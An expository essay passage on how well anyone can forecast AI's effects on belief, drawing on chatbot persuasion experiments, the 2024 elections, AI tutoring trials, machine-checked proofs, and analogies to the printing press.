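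Chatbots' effect on average opinion depends on how many people talk to them. If a tenth of British adults had one conversation with a persuasive chatbot about a tax and moved by 9.4 points, while everyone else's opinion stayed the same, average opinion would shift by 0.9 points, of which about 0.4 would remain a month later. If half of the chatbots argued for the tax and half against it, the average might not move. Daily conversations could have a much larger effect, but the experiments don't show whether a twentieth conversation adds as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

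Experiments can also miss effects that reach everyone, because the control group lives in the same society as the people who talk to the chatbot. If AI changes what journalists write and what friends repeat, it changes the control group's opinions too, and comparing the groups will not reveal that change. Comparisons of cities with and without a printing press have the same weakness, because pamphlets travelled between cities.

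### Behaviour: elections since 2024

Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results of elections in 2024. It also describes some incidents, including automated calls to as many as 20,000 voters in New Hampshire, in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Before the elections, the European Commission's vice-president, Věra Jourová, had likened AI-generated fakes of politicians to an atomic bomb.

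*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that people had overestimated AI's influence and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. It attributes this partly to how people consume information and decide whom to trust. Convincing fakes, however numerous, have little effect if most voters never see them or do not trust whoever shared them. Simon and Altay had made the same argument in 2023, so they did not simply fit an explanation to the outcome.

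*Countdown to the Midterms*, by Linzer and Harper (2025), agrees that AI did not cause the widespread catastrophe some feared, but warns against mistaking this for stability. The warning is reasonable, because 2024 was an easy test. Even a year later, only 7 percent of people in the Reuters Institute's survey used chatbots for news each week. Many of the fears also concerned fake images and recordings, not the long conversations that have since proved persuasive in experiments.

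Election results are also a poor way to detect small effects. NoypiGeeks, a technology site, quotes David Rand, the senior author of Lin's study, as saying that in the team's simulations about one voter in 25 in the US switched their voting intention, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland. If a tenth of American voters had such a conversation and one in 25 of them switched, 0.4 percent of all voters would change sides. If a third of those changes lasted until the vote, the shift would be about 0.13 percent. That could decide a very close election, provided that nearly all the chatbots favoured the same candidate, but nobody could detect it in the final count.

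Simon and Altay are therefore probably right that AI did not transform the elections of 2024. The results cannot rule out small effects, and they are little help in predicting what would happen if most voters relied on the same few assistants. Finding out would require methods closer to those used to study the Reformation. For example, a researcher could compare districts where a chatbot became available at different times for reasons unrelated to politics.

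### Opposite results from AI tutors

Studies in education provide better evidence of what happens when people use AI for months. Learning is also a change in belief, and a test can measure it. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

| Trial | Students | How AI was introduced | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Teachers used it in half of each week's mathematics lessons | +0.26 on mathematics tests |
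| Tennessee, two years | Pupils in 18 middle schools | Pupils could ask it for help in daily remedial mathematics sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on mathematics tests |
| University of Maryland, one semester | 2,379 undergraduates | Instructors added an assistant to their courses | −0.37 on final grades |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student up to about the 60th percentile, and a fall of 0.37 would move the same student down to about the 36th.

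*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such studies, describes the design of the Sierra Leone trial. Researchers randomly assigned 48 classrooms either to use Google's Gemini, set up to guide pupils through problems, or to have their usual lessons. Google DeepMind reported the gain in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) and said that stronger pupils benefited most. Google made the tool, and about a fifth of enrolled pupils are missing from the analysis, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

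*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website, in Tennessee. Pupils gained about as much as others have from Khan Academy without AI. Almost all of them tried the tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Many of their messages were answers with no explanation. Access to the tutor did not lead to much use, just as owning a book did not mean that someone had read it.

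The Maryland trial began because the university's provost wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports that Jing Liu randomly selected 15 of 30 professors to add it to their classes in autumn 2025. The assistant reduced students' engagement, and their grades fell. Grades can reflect attendance and effort as well as knowledge, so students' learning may not have fallen quite as much as their grades.

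AI may work when teachers direct it and fail when students use it as they like, but the three trials cannot establish this because they also differed in country, age, subject, software and method of assessment. Being at university does not by itself explain poor results, since Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found gains when instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses.

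Smaller experiments give mixed evidence on whether guidance in using AI helps students learn. *Experimental Evidence* describes one in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who used AI with a set method for asking questions scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only slides, while those who used AI without the method gained almost nothing. In another, 572 students in Nottingham had a short lesson in Esperanto. Brief advice on how to learn with ChatGPT did not help them, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

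Some of this variation is probably chance. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated survey of research on AI and mathematics learning, lists effects of −0.40 in a study of 86 learners, 1.56 in a study of 60, and 0.15 in a study of 1,628. Small studies often produce extreme results in both directions, and newspapers are more likely to report the extremes.

Comparisons without random assignment are even easier to misread. Liu also studied an AI mathematics tutor that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona could use. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. As Barshay explains, the more frequent users may have been more motivated. Historians have the same difficulty isolating printing's effects when printers settled in towns where people already wanted books.

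AI can match a good human teacher in some circumstances. *StudentBench* (2026) compared 13 AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent gains. But improvement on one test is weak evidence of what a generation will know after growing up with AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers on AI and schooling and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of those tested people in a single short session. AI usually improved students' work while they were using it, but results were mixed when they later worked alone.

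A technological determinist could fairly object that Gemini and Khanmigo are different products, so their different effects do not show that the setting matters. But if different products have different effects, "AI in education" is too broad a cause to have one effect, and a forecast would have to specify the tool, the teacher and the test.

### Mathematics and machine-checked proofs

AI systems have proved conjectures that had resisted mathematicians for decades, so specialists now accept as true some statements that they could not have known to be true two years ago. This effect on expert knowledge is much clearer than any shift in public opinion that researchers have measured so far.

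It happened quickly partly because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author. In a language such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers of early printed astronomical tables had no such quick way to catch a misprint.

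Such checks can also keep up with production, because computers can check thousands of formal proofs without any more referees, whereas twice as many papers at arXiv mean roughly twice as much work for volunteers. A mathematician who thinks AI companies are dishonest can still run the program and accept the result, but a voter who thinks a chatbot is partisan has no equivalent test for its claim that a policy will reduce crime. Even the fact-checking model in the British experiment could only estimate whether a claim was accurate, and its ratings did not always match those of professionals.

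Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what the author says it means in ordinary language, and judge which theorems are worth proving. Most other sciences depend on measurements as well as logic. A computer can find a mistake in a biologist's calculation, but that doesn't show whether the biologist recorded the experiment correctly.

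## How confident a forecast of AI's effects on belief can be

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody could have foreseen what printing would do, so nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He was discussing whether AI might wipe out humanity, but his reasoning applies just as well to AI's effects on belief.

Cowen writes that people can make imperfect short-term predictions about a radical new technology but are bad at predicting even its medium-term effects. He thinks they also grow more pessimistic the longer they argue, because it is easier to describe how the world might end than how all its parts will hold together. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", or treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He adds that the stability Americans grew up with is about to end whatever they do, so they should "take the plunge". He still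 supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

In a reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He argues that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

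Alexander then tries to repair Cowen's argument. Humanity has made about a hundred major inventions since farming began and survived them all, so perhaps the risk from the next one is about zero. But he counters that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which would put the risk at about 100 percent. The two figures differ because they use different reference classes, the sets of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a starting estimate. Alexander also rejects listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each a 1 percent chance, because anyone could then lower the estimated risk by adding harmless outcomes to the list. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent, and complains that Cowen offers only the phrase "distant possibility".

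Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. Cowen is also less agnostic than he sounds, since he forecasts that AI will do considerably more good than harm, and his own rule should apply to that forecast. Cowen's better argument is that doing nothing also has risks, which Alexander hardly discusses.

Alexander also slips when he says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance, because the probability then depends on how the question is worded. "AI will reduce trust in doctors" gets 50 percent if the choices are yes and no, but a third if the choices are that trust will fall, rise or stay the same. He had found the same problem with counting scenarios.

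Cowen's claim about printing is only partly true. In the 1470s Regiomontanus warned that presses could multiply errors, and they did. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, another reply to the essay, makes a similar point about nuclear power. An engineer can say that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect the world. Similarly, a researcher can find out whether a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date without knowing how chatbots will affect democracy.

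Governments can act sensibly without a precise forecast. Suppose a measure costing £1 million would halve the chance of a £100 million harm. It is worth the price if the harm has more than a 2 percent chance of happening, so officials don't need to settle whether the true figure is 5 or 40 percent. If the measure costs £10 million, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and the decision depends on which figure is right.

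Unpredictability is therefore a reason to favour policies that are cheap, reversible and useful in many futures, such as regular surveys of what people believe and where they learned it. It is a poor argument for either a permanent ban or going ahead without precautions. This reasoning also applies to people who don't expect AI to be revolutionary. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend the view that AI is a normal technology, but warn that normal doesn't mean predictable.

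### A reference class of one

A forecaster who starts from printing has a reference class with one member. From one case, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for how often such cases turn out the same way runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, and even that range is valid only if the case was picked at random.

People compare AI to printing, and hardly ever to microfilm, because printing was important. Suppose ten new ways of storing or spreading information had appeared since 1450, and two of them had transformed what people believed. A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an eleventh would do the same would be 20 percent, but someone who looked only at those two would say 100 percent.

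Historians also chose which effects to study after those effects had happened. The early presses printed indulgences, papal bulls and service books. If the Catholic Church had ended the sixteenth century stronger and undivided, historians could now cite these texts to explain how the press had saved it. A forecaster in 1460 would have had to judge whether printing would strengthen the Church or help divide it, without knowing the outcome.

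Simon and Altay use a different reference class, past scares about new media. They borrow the psychologist Amy Orben's phrase "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics" for the way societies repeatedly overreact to new technologies. Past scares suggest that AI will have smaller effects than people fear, while printing suggests very large ones. But this reference class has the same flaw, because people usually call something a panic only after the fear has proved exaggerated.

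### Forecasting from analogies

Analogies can improve forecasts under some conditions. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a method of forecasting from analogies on eight real conflicts whose outcomes they knew. They asked experts to list as many situations similar to a conflict as they could, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then worked out a forecast from these answers.

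Experts who used only their judgement were right 32 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing. With the structured method, 46 percent of forecasts were right, rising to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may just have known more about the conflicts, so their result doesn't show that a second analogy would help everyone equally. The 60 percent figure also doesn't apply to AI forecasts based on Europe in the 1520s, because no forecaster has direct experience of that period.

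The experts also had a list of possible decisions to choose from, whereas someone asking what AI will do to belief has no such list. The method is still better than the usual practice of using only one analogy.

The structured analogies method does not prevent bias, as Green and Armstrong's later work shows. *The Global Warming Alarm* applied it to warnings about climate change. Green and Armstrong collected 71 proposed analogies and kept the 26 that met their criteria, which included calls for strong action and support from experts, politicians and the media. They concluded that none of the 26 alarming forecasts had been accurate.

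In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) looked up the two cases in the study that he knew something about. Warnings about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, had been coded as wrong in direction, as though radon prevented cancer. He understood that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Warnings about power lines had been given the same code, though he thought power lines should count as having no effect. He also doubted that either risk was comparable to climate change, since both were clearly limited in scope. So a researcher can follow a formal procedure and still decide the result by choosing and coding the cases.

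The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt suggested a simpler method in their book *Thinking in Time*. Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) explains that they advised decision makers to list the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one, consider what follows from them, and then do the same with other cases. The political scientist Alexander George agrees that drawing lessons from a single case is dangerous.

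Neustadt and May worried most about comparisons that feel obvious. A passage quoted in Obsidian Rook's *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015) ranks analogies by their allure. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the comparison to the aggression of the 1930s was "irresistible", and everyone agreed on the lesson. Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary* gives another of the book's examples, the swine flu scare of 1976. Officials focused so much on the deadly influenza of 1918 that they neglected important differences, and the pandemic they feared never came.

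Their method is a checklist and, unlike Green and Armstrong's, has no accuracy figures. But applying it quickly suggests that printing may not be the best place to start. Search engines are arguably more like chatbots than printing presses are, since they answer one person's question in private and a few companies control most of the market. They are also recent enough that researchers have good data on their users.

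### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how capable AI would become. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still predicted too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

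The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. Most other medians were fairly close, although forecasters underestimated progress on one cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

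Some predictions about society seem to have erred the other way. In April 2024, Hetzner (2024) reported that two political consultants feared deepfakes, convincing fake recordings made with AI, could sway the American election. Simon and Altay quote a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cite a survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information. But WBHM's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* found that the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes did not arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that they had predicted there would be no misinformation apocalypse.

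Expressions of concern, such as warnings of "Armageddon", are too vague to score as forecasts, but a few people made precise predictions. In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet a Manhattan cocktail that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world that year. Under the terms given in Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018), the video had to get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. In December 2018, Hwang's *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* reported that deepfakes had played no part in the American midterms, and Hwang bet that they would play no significant part in 2020.

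Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, asked a similar question about American candidates in 2018. Later Metaculus questions covered the years when generative AI was spreading. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets a Metaculus baseline score of 0, and a perfect score is 100. The last column of the table converts each score into the constant forecast that would have earned it.

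| Predicted event | Crowd's last forecast | Happened? | Score | Equivalent constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake of a national US candidate gets two million views in 2018 | 20% | No | +63 | 23% |
| A deepfake that causes real damage makes a major front page in 2023 | 75% | Yes | +31 | 62% |
| A politician in a G20 country blames a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025 | 1% | No | −52 | 65% |
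| Meta reports AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior" aimed at the 2024 US election | 66% | No | −84 | 72% |

Both negative scores come from overestimating the chance of an event. On the question about defeated politicians, Metaculus users must have thought the event likely for much of the time the question was open and changed their minds late. But they also gave the front-page deepfake a fairly high chance, and it happened. Four questions are too few to establish a general bias.

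They also reveal very little about belief, since none of the four questions measured whether anyone had changed their mind. The Metaculus question about Meta depended on what the company chose to report about networks of fake accounts on its sites. OpenAI documented more than 20 election influence operations that year, according to Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024). Later research has a similar gap. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, by Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, analysed who posted 231 deepfakes from around the 2024 election and how people engaged with them, but not what viewers believed afterwards.

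The warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* notes that OpenAI banned political campaigns from using its services and stopped users from making images of real people, while TikTok began labelling some AI-generated posts. If these measures worked, the people who raised the alarm were less wrong than the outcome suggests. But Siwei Lyu, an expert on faked media, told PolitiFact that people spreading falsehoods had other ways to do it, so the safeguards explain at most part of the outcome.

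Forecasters did not overestimate every effect of AI on society. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large changes in economic output or employment by now. The evidence is too limited to support a rule that AI's abilities always exceed forecasts and its social effects always fall short of them. The records for both kinds of forecast cover only a few years, and the 2024 elections were an early and easy test.

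### From an experiment to an election

Persuasion experiments let a forecaster start from a measured effect instead of an analogy. Suppose chatbots try to win votes for one candidate in a country where 150 million people vote. The number of votes they change is the number of voters who talk to one, multiplied by the share of those voters who switch, the share of switches that last until election day, and the share of the effect that remains after the other side's messages.

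The first number in the table's middle column, one voter in 25, comes from simulations by Hause Lin's team. The other middle values are illustrative. The low column halves each of them, and the high column doubles each of them.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who switch after a conversation | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Voters who have such a conversation | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Switches that last until the vote | 20% | 40% | 80% |
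| Effect left after opposing messages | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of all voters who change sides | 0.004% | 0.064% | 1.02% |
| Number of voters | 6,000 | 96,000 | 1.5 million |

The high result is 256 times the low one, although no factor is more than double or less than half its middle value. The four factors are unlikely to be all low or all high together. If a forecaster is 90 percent sure of each factor's range and the errors are unrelated, the 90 percent range for the result is roughly 24,000 to 380,000 voters. The range would be wider if the errors were related, and they may well be. For example, a chatbot that people trust would probably attract more users and also persuade more of them.

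Some of the shifts in that range would be large enough to change the result of a close election. Hetzner notes that Donald Trump lost Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a total of 44,000 votes in 2020, and that winning all three would have tied the electoral college. That would have required about 22,000 people in the right places to switch from Biden to Trump, or roughly 0.2 percent of those who voted in the three states. Under the assumptions above, and if the errors are unrelated, the chatbots would have about a one in ten chance of moving at least that share. If conversations reached 20 percent of voters instead of 10, the chance would rise to about one in three.

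Evidence from ordinary campaigns suggests the figures in the middle column may be too high. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. A chatbot might be more persuasive than an advertisement because it can answer a voter's objections.

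The last factor is the hardest to estimate, and it could be negative. If the other candidate's supporters had more persuasive chatbots, or reached more undecided voters, the first candidate would lose votes overall. A forecaster could then estimate AI's persuasiveness correctly and still predict the wrong winner.

The calculation also covers only direct persuasion. Tech Brew mentions a growing tendency to dismiss real campaign photographs as AI fakes, which voters may do without ever having spoken to a chatbot or seen a deepfake. Newspapers could lose readers to chatbots and stop covering local politics, which would change what everyone in a town knows, including people who never use AI. These effects on trust and institutions could be larger than the direct effect, and no experiment has measured them.

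A similar calculation for Luther's pamphlets would have left out the city councils that adopted Reformation laws, which changed church services even for townspeople no pamphlet had convinced.

### Predictions that can turn out wrong

A forecast of AI's effects on belief is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. They may disagree even when the question seems simple. According to interest.co.nz, an argument broke out on prediction markets over which bets should pay out after *Time* magazine announced its person of the year.

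A forecaster can avoid most such arguments by stating the outcome, population, comparison, date and probability in advance. Crootof's bet had an outcome and a date, and it covered election campaigns anywhere in the world. It needed no comparison because it was about whether something would happen, not what effect it would have. A claim that AI will change belief needs one because beliefs change for many other reasons.

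The prediction that AI will do to journalists what printing did to priests is vague, but forecasters can use the Reuters Institute's annual survey to state one version of it precisely.

| Part | Scorable version |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The share of people who say they trust the news falls by at least three percentage points more in one group of countries than in another |
| Population | Adults in the countries and territories the survey covers |
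| Comparison | The third of these places where weekly use of chatbots for news grew most, against the third where it grew least |
| Date | Between the 2026 and 2029 surveys |
| Probability | 30% |

The 30 percent is only an example. The forecast would score −74 on Metaculus's scale if the predicted gap appeared and +49 if it did not. One result would be weak evidence about the forecaster's judgment, since they could have been unlucky. But if someone made a hundred such forecasts at 30 percent and sixty came true, they would clearly have been underestimating these effects.

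Even if the gap appeared, it would not prove that chatbots reduce trust, since distrust may also lead people to chatbots. An experiment would give better evidence of cause and effect if it randomly gave some people free access to a chatbot for a year and compared their trust in the news with that of a similar group without it. But it would miss changes that affect both groups.

How confident a forecaster should be depends on the outcome and how far ahead it is. Someone who studied the trend in the share of people who get news from chatbots each week could probably predict next year's share to within a few percentage points. A careful forecaster estimating the effect of persuasive chatbots on a single election should accept a range in which the highest figure is at least ten times the lowest. The history of printing gives no basis for a reliable probability that AI will divide a religion or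 create a new kind of science over the next century.

Even good scores wouldn't show that forecasters had asked the right questions. A merchant in Mainz in 1460 could have given odds on the price of a Bible in 1500, but hardly on how many German cities would be Protestant a century later, because nobody had yet used the word "Protestant".
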